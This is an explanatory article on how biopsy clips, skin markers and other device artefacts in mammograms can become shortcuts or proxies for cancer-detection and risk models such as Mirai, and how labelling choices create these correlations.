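# Biopsy clips and other device artefacts as shortcuts in mammography AI

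## What biopsy clips are and how a model sees them

A biopsy clip (also called a biopsy marker or tissue marker) is an object a few millimetres long, usually metal, that a radiologist leaves in the breast at the site of a needle biopsy. It blocks X-rays far better than breast tissue does, so it appears on later mammograms (X-ray images of the compressed breast) as a small, bright, sharp-edged shape. Many clinics now use software that looks for cancer in mammograms, and most of it consists of neural networks trained on large archives of past exams, some of which show clips. If clips appear more often in the exams with cancer than in the rest, a network can learn to score the clip instead of the tissue, an error that researchers call a shortcut. Any other device artefact, meaning a mark in the image made by an object or machine rather than by breast tissue, can have the same effect.

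### Why radiologists leave a clip behind

In a needle biopsy, a radiologist guides a hollow needle into a suspicious spot using ultrasound, X-ray or MRI and takes out cores of tissue for a pathologist to examine. Some needles use a vacuum and can remove a small lesion completely, which leaves the surgeon without a visible target if the pathologist finds cancer. *Selection of Breast Biopsy Markers* (Moseley, Adrada and colleagues, 2026) links the first marker that the US Food and Drug Administration approved, in 1995, to this problem. By 2003 markers were standard practice after X-ray-guided biopsies, and they later became standard after ultrasound- and MRI-guided biopsies too. Chemotherapy before surgery creates a similar problem, because a tumour can shrink until no scan shows it. In a 1999 study that Moseley and colleagues cite, the metal marker was the only remaining sign of the tumour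 in 47% of patients by the time of preoperative imaging.

Clips are useful in women without cancer too. A radiologist who sees one years later knows that the spot has already been sampled, and clips of different shapes help tell two old biopsy sites apart. Clip use varies. *Image-guided breast biopsy and localisation*, from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a marker as optional after needle biopsies in general but always placed after MRI-guided ones. In *Quantification of breast biopsy clip marker artifact on routine breast MRI sequences*, Kremser, Gruber and colleagues (2024) tested four common clips at an Innsbruck hospital that routinely places one after ultrasound-guided biopsies.

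### Materials, shapes and gel

In *Biopsy Marker Standardization* (2019), Portnow, Thornton and colleagues counted 38 shapes from six manufacturers among the markers their New York cancer centre had encountered between 2012 and 2018. Trade names include ribbon, coil, heart, hourglass, top hat and stoplight. Most markers are titanium or stainless steel, some are nitinol (an alloy of nickel and titanium), and a few are coated ceramic or a metal-free polymer that still shows on an X-ray. The "mini cork" measures 1.8 by 0.9 mm and the "cork" 3.0 by 1.4 mm, while the expanding nitinol designs run from 7 to 12 mm. Moseley and colleagues report that markers have grown from 1–3 mm in early designs to 8–9 mm in recent ones, since larger markers are easier to find with ultrasound. An old archive used to train a network may therefore include few images of the large clips that women carry today.

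Even specialists misread clips. The same clip can look quite different from another angle. Portnow and colleagues found examples of clips that resembled calcifications (specks of calcium that, in some patterns, are a sign of cancer) and of calcifications that resembled clips. A clip's shape may also be unclear on tomosynthesis, which images the breast as a stack of thin slices.

Some markers have a plug of absorbable material around the metal. A hydrogel plug absorbs water from the tissue and, according to Moseley and colleagues, swells to up to 200% of its original size within 24 hours. On a mammogram, the swollen gel can look like a small mass. Glazebrook, Brandt and Reynolds (2011), in *Mammographic, Sonographic, and MR Findings Following HydroMARK Clip Placement*, reviewed 206 hydrogel clips in 203 women. Mammograms taken directly after the biopsy showed a faint tubular density around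 the clip in 53 of 202 cases. All 21 follow-up mammograms, taken 2 to 13 months later, showed a tubular soft-tissue mass around the clip. However, *Options to Determine Pathological Response of Axillary Lymph Node Metastasis*, a review of lymph-node marking, states that only the metal coil shows on a mammogram. The 2011 work is a conference abstract with few follow-up images, but it reports what radiologists saw in the breast itself, and Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, also list gel markers among the things that can mimic small masses. The metal is permanent, but the plug eventually disappears. Collagen plugs are gone within six to eight weeks, according to *Preoperative Localization and Surgical Margins in Conservative Breast Surgery*, and hydrogel dissolves more slowly.

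### What happens to the clip afterwards

If the biopsy is benign, the clip stays in the breast indefinitely. If it shows cancer, the surgeon uses the clip as a target and normally removes it with the tumour, and an X-ray of the removed tissue confirms that the clip is there. Sometimes the surgeon misses it. Moseley and colleagues report residual cancer at 39% of the markers left behind after cancer surgery and recommend removing these markers and sampling the tissue.

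A clip also does not always lie in the lesion. Swoboda, Deeg and colleagues (2026), in *Hydrogel-Coated Clips Are Associated with a Higher Risk of Dislocation*, followed 350 patients with four types of clip. Depending on the type, between 9% and 38% of clips lay outside the lesion, either from the start or after shifting later, and hydrogel clips had the highest rate. All of these patients had a mammogram immediately after the biopsy, so the same clip can appear in an image from that day, in another from the weeks before cancer surgery, and, if the result was benign, in routine mammograms for decades.

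### Other objects in the image

Surgical clips are pieces of metal that a surgeon leaves behind, often to outline the bed of a removed tumour. Portnow and colleagues give their length as 6 mm and warn that a thin 5 mm biopsy marker can look much like one. Skin markers are radio-opaque stickers that a technologist puts on the skin, such as a circle for a mole or a triangle for a lump that can be felt. Breast implants absorb much more radiation than tissue and appear as large white areas that can hide part of the breast. Pacemakers lie under the skin of the chest, and part of the device or its leads can appear in the image. The compression paddle is the plate that flattens the breast, and the support structure of a small paddle sometimes shows at the edge of the image. View markers are letters burned into the image that give the side and the view.

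Few mammograms show such objects, but a large archive contains thousands that do. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, examined the records of about 40,000 people in OPTIMAM, a British research database of mammograms, and found bright areas caused by an implant or medical device in 0.9% of images and 6.5% of people. They add that clips and devices might change the exposure the machine sets and disrupt the image processing. If so, an object alters more of the image than the area it covers.

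### Exams and BI-RADS

A screening exam is a routine mammogram of a woman without symptoms. It usually consists of two images of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at an angle from the side (the mediolateral oblique view). In a diagnostic exam, the radiologist investigates a symptom or a suspicious finding and adds further views as needed.

A case report, *Rosai-Dorfman Disease of the Breast*, shows how several of these objects can enter one woman's record. Her diagnostic mammogram showed a skin marker over a palpable lump and an asymmetry in the tissue beneath it. Ultrasound showed a solid mass with irregular borders. The radiologist took core samples, placed a coil-shaped clip and ordered another mammogram to check the clip's position. The pathologist found inflammation but no malignancy, so the last mammogram showed a new clip in a breast without cancer.

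Radiologists sum up an exam with a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale of assessments. Teaching material from the University of Washington pairs the lower categories with the action that follows:

| BI-RADS | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | More imaging |
| 1 | Negative | Next exam in a year |
| 2 | Benign | Next exam in a year |
| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up in six months |
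| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |

Category 5 means a finding is highly suggestive of cancer, and category 6 means a biopsy has already proven cancer. Categories 0 to 5 record a radiologist's opinion of the images, while pathology or follow-up establishes whether the woman had cancer.

### Training on labels without a location

A detector learns from exams with known answers. The easiest answer to collect is an exam-level label, which is 1 if pathology confirmed a cancer within a set period, often a year, and 0 otherwise. Hospital records supply these labels in bulk. Outlining a tumour takes a specialist's time, and many datasets have outlines for only some of their cancers. Of the 7,978 people with a malignant outcome in the data that Goldring and colleagues selected, 3,197 (about 40%) had expert annotations.

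During training, the network turns the pixels of an exam into a score *p* between 0 and 1. A loss function measures the error, usually as −log *p* for an exam with cancer and −log(1 − *p*) for an exam without. With natural logarithms, a cancer exam that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The training algorithm calculates how each of the network's weights affects the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch of exams.

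This procedure doesn't use the tumour's position. The four full-size images hold tens of millions of pixels, and the label gives one bit of information about the whole set. Any feature that separates exams labelled one from those labelled zero lowers the loss, whether it is a spiky mass, a clip or a burned-in letter. Lesion outlines help because engineers can then penalise high scores elsewhere in the image. They help less with clips than with most other artefacts, because a well-placed clip sits inside the outlined lesion.

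### Four measures of performance

Suppose a model scores 1,000 screening exams, 10 of which contain cancer, and flags every exam that scores above a threshold. It flags 8 of the 10 exams with cancer and 99 of the 990 without.

- Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of cancer-free exams that it flags: 99 of 990, or 10%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged exams that contain cancer: 8 of 107, or about 7.5%.
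- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer exam scores higher than a randomly chosen cancer-free one. Here there are 10 × 990 = 9,900 such pairs; if the cancer exam has the higher score in 8,910 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Chance gives 0.5.

The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common cancer is. Developers often test on an enriched dataset, which has a larger share of cancers than a screening population. With 500 cancers in 1,000 exams and the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the model would flag 400 cancers and 50 cancer-free exams, for a positive predictive value of 89% instead of 7.5%.

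An overall false positive rate can also hide a difference between groups. If 90 of the 990 cancer-free exams show a clip, and the model flags 27 of those 90 and 72 of the other 900, the overall rate is still 10% (99 of 990), but it is 30% with a clip and 8% without. Sensitivity has a similar weakness. Ambinder and colleagues point out that the usual exam-level figure counts a cancer as detected whenever the exam's overall score is high enough, even if the score came from a scar or clip elsewhere in the breast. They therefore also report how often the software marked the cancer itself.

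### How many pixels a clip covers

Engineers often shrink mammograms to save memory, and a network can respond to a clip only if it is still detectable in the smaller image. On an assumed detector with pixels 0.07 mm wide, an image 4,096 pixels tall covers about 29 cm, and a 3 mm clip spans 3 ÷ 0.07, or about 43 pixels. At half resolution, the clip spans about 21 pixels. If the whole image is shrunk to a height of 224 pixels, a common input size for networks designed for photographs, each pixel covers 1.28 mm and the clip spans 2.3 pixels. If the original image were only 3,328 pixels tall, the clip would span 2.9 pixels at that size. The marker sizes below come from Portnow and colleagues, and the detector is the one assumed here.

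| Marker | Length | Full resolution | Half resolution | Height of 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini cork | 1.8 mm | 26 pixels | 13 pixels | 1.4 pixels |
| Cork | 3.0 mm | 43 pixels | 21 pixels | 2.3 pixels |
| Surgical clip | 6 mm | 86 pixels | 43 pixels | 4.7 pixels |
| Largest nitinol marker | 12 mm | 171 pixels | 86 pixels | 9.4 pixels |

These lengths assume the marker lies parallel to the detector. A marker pointing towards the X-ray source casts a shorter shadow. A cork, for example, is only 1.4 mm thick, which is 20 pixels at full resolution and about one pixel in the smallest image.

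At full or half resolution, a network has enough detail to tell a ribbon-shaped clip from a coil-shaped one, and a clip from most calcifications. It could therefore learn to ignore clips as a class or to rely on them. At a height of 224 pixels, a small clip loses its shape and becomes a bright dot, which the network would struggle to tell from a coarse benign calcification. A 12 mm marker still leaves a visible streak at that size.

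A clip can remain visible after the image is shrunk, so shrinking may not protect a model from it. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, and here each new pixel replaces more than 300 old ones. A speck of calcium 0.3 mm across would fill about a twentieth of a new pixel and almost vanish into the background. The cork clip is metal and covers the area of two or three new pixels, so it should remain one of the brightest points in the breast. This arithmetic suggests that a low-resolution model loses the fine signs of cancer before it loses the clip, though it is no substitute for a test on a trained network. Models that work on crops of the original image receive both the fine signs and the clip in full detail.

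## When a clip is a shortcut and when it is a fair clue

When a model receives a mammogram that shows a biopsy clip in full detail, it may ignore the clip, mistake it for a lesion, or raise its score because clips were associated with cancer in the training data. Whether raising the score is an error or a reasonable use of evidence depends on what the developers want the model to predict, and on whether clips are still associated with that outcome in the clinics that use it.

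### Shortcut, confounder, proxy, distractor and leak

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. It distinguishes them from overfitted rules, which work on the training images but fail on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the images differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule still works on those images. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons using images that always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network relied on the positions, so it did well on new images with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

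If a developer sets aside a random tenth of a hospital's archive for testing, clips will be associated with cancer in the test images as well as the training images, so a model that relies on clips will score well. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The developer of a cancer detector wants it to find a tumour in today's image, while the developer of a risk model wants an estimate of future cancer and may be happy for the model to use any relevant information in the image.

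In epidemiology, a confounder is a common cause that links two things which do not affect each other. Benign breast disease, for example, leads to the biopsy that leaves a clip and is associated with a higher risk of later cancer, but the clip does not affect that risk. Writers on radiology AI often use the word for the visible object instead. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, call a chest tube a confounder for models that look for a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the tube to treat the collapsed lung, so a model can learn to detect the tube and then miss collapsed lungs in patients without one.

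A proxy is a visible feature that stands in for a fact relevant to the outcome. A clip is a proxy for an earlier biopsy, and its reliability depends on how many biopsied women have one. A distractor causes a false alarm because it looks like a lesion. For example, a model could misclassify a small clip as a calcification, or a swollen gel plug as a mass, even if its training data contained no clips.

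Label leakage means that the model's input contains information that exists only because someone had already begun to work out the answer. A clip always leaks the fact that a radiologist found the spot suspicious enough to sample. It doesn't leak the pathologist's finding, because the radiologist places the clip before the pathologist sees the tissue. A clip comes close to revealing the diagnosis only in a dataset with few clips from benign biopsies.

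The same clip can be a proxy for a biopsy, leak a radiologist's suspicion to the model, and turn out to be a shortcut once a clinic starts using the model.

### Dataset bias and model bias

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dataset bias from model bias. Dataset bias is a difference in cancer prevalence between exams with and without some attribute. Model bias is a model's tendency to give higher scores to exams with the attribute, whether or not cancer is present. The study covered view markers, data source, exam type and scanner but not clips, though the distinction applies to clips too.

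Suppose that 20% of the exams with a clip in an archive contain cancer, against 2% of the rest. This is dataset bias, and a list of clips and outcomes is enough to establish it. Establishing model bias requires the model's scores. If cancer-free exams score 0.15 on average with a clip and 0.05 without one, the model is biased towards clips. A model trained on this archive might not have that bias, while one trained on data in which clips and cancer were unrelated might have it because it responds to clips as it does to calcifications.

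A gap in the scores doesn't prove that the clip caused it. A radiologist sampled the tissue around the clip because it looked abnormal, and after a benign result much of that tissue is often still there, so the model may be responding to the tissue instead. To find out, researchers have to change only the clip in the image.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that clips endanger mammography AI rests on four premises:

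1. The model can detect the clip.
2. Clips go with cancer labels in the model's training data.
3. The model uses the clip to set its score.
4. The correlation fails, or becomes much weaker, where clinics use the model.

The easiest thing to check is whether the model can detect a clip. Researchers can train a network to find clips in images of the size the model receives, as Schnitzler, Ruppert and colleagues set out to do for surgical clips, with 922 training images, in *Automatic Detection of Post-Operative Clips in Mammography* (2024). They can also test whether a simple classifier can predict the presence of a clip from the model's internal features, a method that Tsue and colleagues used for other attributes. To check whether clips correlate with cancer, someone has to record which training exams show a clip and compare cancer rates between exams with and without one. Few archives come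 with such a record.

To show that a model uses a clip, researchers have to test the model itself, most directly by comparing its scores for the same exam with and without the clip. To show that the clip is a shortcut, they also need cancer rates among women with and without clips in the clinic where the model runs. If the correlation the model learned between clips and cancer holds there, the clip is not a shortcut.

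Even if a network can detect clips and clips correlate with cancer, the network may not use them. During training, the signal to raise a cancer exam's score *p* has a strength of 1 − *p* (measured on the log-odds scale, with the loss function described earlier). The signal is 0.01 for a cancer that the network already scores at 0.99 from the tissue, and 0.90 for one that it scores at 0.10. Most of the training signal for learning clips therefore comes from cancers that the network can't yet recognise by their tissue. A network that learns masses and calcifications first may gain little from clips.

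A network may also learn to detect the clip early in training, because a clip is a simple, high-contrast shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss function encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. The network's design also matters. In the example with stars and moons, a convolutional network could not have used position, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. A correlation in the data creates what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut opportunity, but whether a given network uses it has to be tested.

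Tsue and colleagues removed all breast tissue from mammograms, leaving only the burned-in view markers, and trained a model on what remained. It reached an AUC of 0.691 on American exams, so the markers carried information about cancer. But the experiment didn't measure how much a model trained on whole images would rely on them.

A high AUC doesn't prove that a model relies on tissue rather than clips. Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology and advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the same result. The rule puts the burden of proof on developers who claim that their model relies on tissue, but it doesn't show that the model relies on clips.

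### Four hard cases

A clip from a benign biopsy ten years ago marks a spot that held no cancer, but the woman's overall risk is above average. *Long-Term Risk of Breast Cancer after Diagnosis of Benign Breast Disease*, a study of women screened between the ages of 50 and 69, found about 70% more breast cancer in those with benign breast disease than in those without, and the difference persisted for 20 years. A detector that raised its score slightly for such a clip would be roughly right about the woman's risk, but the clip would not justify marking that spot as a cancer.

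Whether a clip is a fair clue or a shortcut depends on how much it raises the score. Suppose the tissue alone justifies a 1% chance of cancer, or odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying the odds by 1.7 gives a chance of about 1.7%. Now suppose a model learned from an archive in which 30% of the exams with clips contained cancer, against 1% of the others. The odds ratio in that archive is (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99), or about 42. If the model applies that ratio in full, the same woman's score rises to 30%. Both calculations correctly raise the estimate, but a score of 30% would lead to unnecessary tests for a woman with an old, harmless biopsy. The archive figures are invented, and real models may give clips far less weight.

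A clip in a cancer awaiting surgery is much closer to pure leakage. Tsue and colleagues labelled an exam as cancer if a biopsy within 12 months was malignant or if the exam had a BI-RADS 6 assessment (cancer already proven). Under such a rule, a mammogram taken between the biopsy and the operation counts as a positive example, and it often shows a clip. The tumour is usually visible too, so a high score is correct, but it is unclear whether the network detected the tumour or the clip. If chemotherapy has shrunk the tumour out of sight, the clip may be the network's best evidence for the correct label.

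A detector that learned from these exams to associate clips with cancer would overestimate cancer risk in screening. Women awaiting cancer surgery don't attend routine screening, and surgeons normally remove the clip with the cancer, so most biopsy clips in a screening population should come from benign biopsies. A clip in that population indicates only a modest increase in risk, rather than the near-certain cancer it indicated in the training data.

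Surgical clips left after a lumpectomy, an operation that removes the tumour and keeps the breast, are a better clue. They outline the tumour bed, which is the most probable area for a relapse, according to Schnitzler and colleagues. Radiologists look closely at that area for this reason, and a model that did the same would be using the woman's history to help decide where to look. The model would still be wrong to treat the clip itself as a sign of tumour, since surgical clips stay in the breast through many cancer-free follow-up exams.

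This case is relevant to Mirai, a widely studied model that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021), in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, trained it on recurrences as well as first cancers. To compare it fairly with an older model, they excluded 161 of the 7,166 test patients because of an earlier breast cancer. They had split the patients at random, so the training set of 56,786 probably included about 1,300 such women. The Swedish dataset used for a further test also excluded women with implants or an earlier breast cancer. Mirai could therefore have learned from surgical clips, but its main accuracy figures come from women who are unlikely to have them.

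In the last case, a technologist has put a triangle on the skin over a lump that the woman can feel. The lump is a real symptom, and the triangle marks it before anyone knows the diagnosis. Cancer is also much more common in diagnostic exams, where triangles usually appear, than in screening exams. In the American data of Tsue and colleagues, 10.2% of diagnostic exams in the test set contained cancer, compared with 0.9% of screening exams. The 10.2% covers diagnostic exams done for any reason, so the rate for lumps may differ. A model that raises its score for a triangle is using it as a proxy for the lump, which any doctor would consider.

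If a triangle raises the model's score, a radiologist who has already considered the lump and treats the score as an independent opinion on the tissue would count the lump twice. Triangles can also make a model look better than it is. If it finds more cancers under triangles than elsewhere, that is partly because the women had already found the lumps.

### Past biopsy as a risk factor

A clip is a fairer clue for a model that predicts cancer years ahead, because an earlier biopsy is an established risk factor even when the result was benign. Pathologists divide benign results into three groups. In nonproliferative disease, such as simple cysts, the cells lining the ducts have multiplied little or not at all. In proliferative disease without atypia, they have multiplied but look normal. In atypical hyperplasia, they have multiplied and have some features of early cancer.

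Sherman, Vierkant and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Breast Disease and Breast Cancer Risk in the Percutaneous Biopsy Era*, followed 4,819 women who had benign biopsies at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota between 2002 and 2013, when needle biopsies were in common use. Two pathologists reviewed the specimens without knowing the women's outcomes. Follow-up began six months after the biopsy, so cancers found soon after it did not inflate the figures. Overall, the women developed breast cancer at 1.95 times the rate of the general population. The table gives the results by type of finding and each type's share of benign results, taken from *Risk factors for breast cancer development by tumor characteristics among women*.

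| Result of the biopsy | Share of benign results | Cancers relative to the general population | Cancer within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferative | About 65% | 1.42 | 4.3% |
| Proliferative without atypia | About 30% | 2.19 | 6.6% |
| Atypical hyperplasia | 3–4% | 3.91 | 14.6% |
| General population (expected) | | 1.00 | 2.9% |

Cancer risk also varied with the number of lesions. Women with three or more areas of atypia had 5.29 times the expected number of cancers, and women with three or more areas of nonproliferative disease had 2.40 times the expected number.

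An earlier study of 9,087 women by Hartmann and colleagues found a similar pattern, with relative risks of 1.27 for nonproliferative disease, 1.88 for proliferative disease without atypia and 4.24 for atypia. *Breast Cancer*, a literature review, adds that the risk in this cohort remained elevated for 25 years after the biopsy. Sources disagree somewhat about nonproliferative changes, the most common result. *The Complex Path from Mammary Ductal Hyperplasia to Breast Cancer* describes women with only these changes as having no significantly increased risk. However, it also cites Hartmann's figure of 1.27, whose confidence interval of 1.15 to 1.41 excludes 1, so the increase seems to be real but small.

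Many other studies use women with nonproliferative disease as the baseline, which changes the meaning of the ratios. *A systematic review of determinants of breast cancer risk among women* cites pooled ratios on this baseline of 1.76 for proliferative disease without atypia and 3.93 for atypia. Sherman's 3.91 for atypia becomes about 2.8 on the same baseline (3.91 ÷ 1.42), so it is lower than the pooled figure, although the two look nearly identical. *The impact of mammographic screening on the subsequent breast cancer risk* also uses this baseline, and reports separate results for the periods before and after mammography became common. In the later period, the ratio was still 3.69 for atypia but only 1.12 for proliferative disease without atypia (confidence interval 0.73 to 1.74), which shows that atypia is the part of a biopsy result that most clearly separates women by risk. The difference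 between the periods was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that screening changed the risk.

A clip doesn't provide that information. Weighting Sherman's ten-year figures by the shares in the table gives an average of about 5.4% for a woman with a benign biopsy of unknown type. That is too high for most of these women (4.3%) and much too low for women with atypia (14.6%). The share of atypia is also uncertain. CancerNetwork's *New Model Can Assess Breast Cancer Risk in Women With Atypical Hyperplasia* puts it at about 10% of benign biopsies. If the nonproliferative share fell to 60% as a result, the average would be 6.0%, and the two groups would be just as hard to tell apart.

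These ratios describe women who had a biopsy, not all of whom have a clip. If a surgeon removes an area of atypia after the needle biopsy, the clip normally comes out with the tissue. Some of the women at highest risk may therefore have no clip on later mammograms, so women with a visible clip could have a lower average risk than women with benign biopsies overall.

### Mirai and the clip clusters

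Mirai takes the four standard views of a screening exam. An image encoder turns each view into a list of numbers, another network combines the four lists, and a final layer gives the risk for each of the next five years. Yala and colleagues trained it on 210,819 exams from Massachusetts General Hospital. They also trained it to predict, from the images, the risk factors used in the Tyrer-Cuzick model, a standard statistical calculator, so that hospitals without those records could still use Mirai. The calculator's inputs include earlier biopsies and atypia, so this extra task probably rewarded the network for inferring a woman's biopsy history from the images, where a clip is the most visible trace of a biopsy.

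*Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* describes Mirai as largely a black box and finds it unclear why the model appears to perform well. In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring patterns in Mirai's internal features and found that clips or skin markers dominated some of these patterns.

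They used 72,268 screening mammograms from 47,174 patients at NYU Langone Health in New York and resized each view to 1,664 by 2,048 pixels. They divided the exams into 35,206 for clustering, 10,972 for validation and 26,090 for testing, and excluded cases with visible cancer from the validation and test groups. They then cut each image into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, discarded patches that were more than 90% background, and ran the rest through Mirai's image encoder. A clustering algorithm grouped patches with similar encodings, using soft assignments so that one patch could belong partly to several clusters.

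For each image, the researchers calculated each cluster's share of the tissue area, then fitted a logistic regression to these shares to predict cancer within five years. The model gives the log-odds of cancer as *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, where *x*₁ is the share of cluster 1 and *b*₁ is its coefficient. A positive coefficient means that images with more of that cluster have a higher predicted risk. Because the shares add up to one, more of one cluster means less of another, so each coefficient can be interpreted only relative to the others.

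Jia and colleagues looked at typical patches from the clusters with the highest positive coefficients. These patches showed dense tissue (C37 and C65), linear patterns in the supporting tissue (C19 and C116), or scattered microcalcifications without a suspicious group (C126 and C63). Biopsy clips or skin markers dominated the patches from C70 and C74. Patches in the risk-raising clusters had a more uneven texture overall than those in the risk-lowering ones. The share of risk-raising patches increased with breast density, and the women who contributed them were older, at 59.2 years on average against 56.3.

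This is direct evidence on clips, and it supports the premise that the model can detect them. At this image size, a 3 mm clip spans about 21 pixels on the detector assumed earlier, less than a tenth of the width of a patch. If patches containing such a small object still cluster together, Mirai's encoder must respond strongly to it. The regression also suggests that these objects correlate with later cancer in the New York data. Yala and colleagues trained Mirai on a different dataset, from Boston, but the New York result makes a similar correlation there more plausible.

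The regression by Jia and colleagues doesn't show that Mirai raises a woman's score because of a clip. They fitted it separately, on cluster proportions, so its coefficients are not Mirai's. Mirai's later layers could give clips a large weight or none. Nobody tested whether Mirai's score changed when a clip was removed from an image. Clips and skin markers also share the two clusters, and the paper reports no separate effect for either, no count of women with clips and no adjustment for known biopsies. Jia and colleagues didn't exclude visible cancers from the clustering exams, and they don't specify which exams they used to estimate the coefficients. If they used the clustering exams, cancers already present may have contributed to the result.

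The paper's abstract lists clips among "shortcut artifacts", while its discussion suggests that the clip and skin-marker clusters may be proxies for a clinical history associated with higher risk. The evidence is consistent with both descriptions.

### Real history or local practice

On the more favourable reading, Mirai uses the clip as evidence of a past biopsy, which is relevant to risk. Women with benign breast disease have a higher rate of cancer for decades. Many hospitals lack complete records of biopsies done elsewhere, but a clip stays in the breast when a woman changes hospital. The association in New York slightly supports this reading, because the hospital there had no part in training the model. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish spurious confounders, such as a patient's location in intensive care, from significant ones, such as demographics, and call for more work on telling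 them apart. Biopsy history is clearly a significant confounder.

On a less favourable reading, a clip reflects a particular clinic's practice. Hospitals differ in when they place clips, so women with the same history can have different images. A woman who had a biopsy before clips were routine looks as if she never had a biopsy. If a model learned what clips indicate at one hospital, its estimates could shift at a hospital with different practices, even if the women's underlying risk were the same.

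Mirai's results elsewhere don't show which of these readings is right, because none of them isolates women with clips. Yala and colleagues reported a C-index (a version of AUC for outcomes spread over time) of 0.76 in Boston, 0.81 in Sweden and 0.79 in Taiwan. Other studies have found weaker performance. *MamaDino* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.66 to 0.69 across age groups for three-year risk in women from Oxford, and *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a C-index of 0.63 in Mexican women, falling to 0.55 on one make of scanner. The studies also differ in their populations, scanners and selection of cases.

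RSNA's *Evaluation of Mirai on ChiMEC high-risk cohort* is a little more relevant because benign breast disease was unusually common in the women tested. Based on experiments with mirrored images, it reports that Mirai may depend on premalignant patterns in the breast that later develops cancer. An old clip is also in only one breast, so dependence on one side wouldn't by itself show whether the model was responding to tissue or to the clip.

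A recorded biopsy result avoids several of these problems. The risk calculator of the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, an American research network, uses this result as an input. Its page *Biopsy Result* sorts diagnoses into groups that include proliferative changes with and without atypia, a distinction that a clip can't show. A doctor can check and correct a recorded result, but can't see how much a clip contributed to an AI model's overall score.

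One finding may count against this proposal. When Yala and colleagues gave Mirai the recorded risk factors instead of letting it predict them from the image, its five-year AUC did not improve significantly (P = 0.27). The records may add little to what the tissue already shows, but the result would be the same if Mirai was already getting part of the biopsy history from clips. The comparison also covered all the risk factors together, so it can't show what a record of atypia alone would add for the few women who have it.

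## How clips come to be correlated with cancer labels

When a radiologist first finds a cancer on a screening mammogram, it hasn't been biopsied yet, so the image can't show a clip marking it. Any clip in the image comes from an earlier biopsy, usually a benign one. A dataset of only such exams therefore provides little basis for associating clips with cancer. The association appears when developers add exams taken after the biopsy, or when they choose cancer-free exams in a way that excludes those with clips.

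### Exams between the biopsy and the operation

At a hospital that routinely places clips, mammograms taken between a cancer biopsy and surgery show a clip. A woman who has chemotherapy before surgery may have several such mammograms over months.

Whether exams with clips count as cancers in the training data depends on the labelling rule. The most direct link between clips and cancer labels comes from a rule that labels every BI-RADS 6 exam (cancer already proven) as cancer, like the one Tsue and colleagues used. *The EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)* (Jeong, Vey and colleagues, 2022) describes a large archive from Emory University in Atlanta whose training and validation part includes 1,088 of these exams. *Benign Share Benefit to Malignant*, a study of breast cancer classification, used 7,219 EMBED mammograms from categories 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Detecting clips would help a network distinguish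 category 5 (strongly suspected cancer) from category 6.

Labelling exams by date can also correlate clips with cancer. Developers often label an exam as cancer if a malignant pathology result falls within a set number of days of it. If they count results from both before and after the exam, they include exams taken just after the biopsy. Counting only later results can still include these exams, because surgery to remove the cancer produces another pathology report. If a woman has a biopsy in February, a mammogram in March and a lumpectomy in April, the March mammogram shows a clip and is labelled cancer because of the April report. To avoid this, developers have to find the date of the first malignant result and discard the exams between that date and the surgery.

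*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) avoids most of the problem in another way, by using each EMBED patient's earliest screening exam. The study identified cancers from biopsy results within 180 days of that exam and excluded patients who had only diagnostic exams. The earliest screening exam normally comes before any biopsy it leads to, but it can still show a clip from a biopsy done before the archive begins in 2013.

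### Diagnostic exams as a source of cancers

Developers add diagnostic exams to their training data because screening finds few cancers. The American training data of Tsue and colleagues included 850 cancers from 94,363 screening exams and 2,617, three quarters of the total, from 25,749 diagnostic exams.

Many of those cancers would have had no clip, since a diagnostic exam often comes before any biopsy. Other diagnostic exams check a new clip or help a surgeon plan an operation. Others follow up a benign biopsy and show a clip in a breast without cancer. Diagnostic exams therefore add clips to both the cancer and cancer-free classes, in proportions that depend on how a hospital schedules its patients. At Johns Hopkins, according to Ambinder and colleagues, women have a diagnostic mammogram about a year after a lumpectomy and then return to routine screening. A hospital that kept these women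 in diagnostic imaging for longer would collect more cancer-free diagnostic exams with surgical clips.

### Cancer-free exams without clips

The correlation can also come from how developers choose cancer-free exams. A developer who wants clear negatives might use only exams from women with no record of a biopsy. Few of those exams would show a clip, so most of the clips in the dataset would belong to women with cancer, even if only a small share of the cancers had one.

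An archive's categories can encourage researchers to train a network on only malignant and normal cases, which would leave out the women most likely to have had a benign biopsy. OPTIMAM, the British database, separates women with normal results from those with benign lesions. In the selection of about 40,000 women that Goldring and colleagues examined, 21,360 had normal results and 7,941 had benign lesions.

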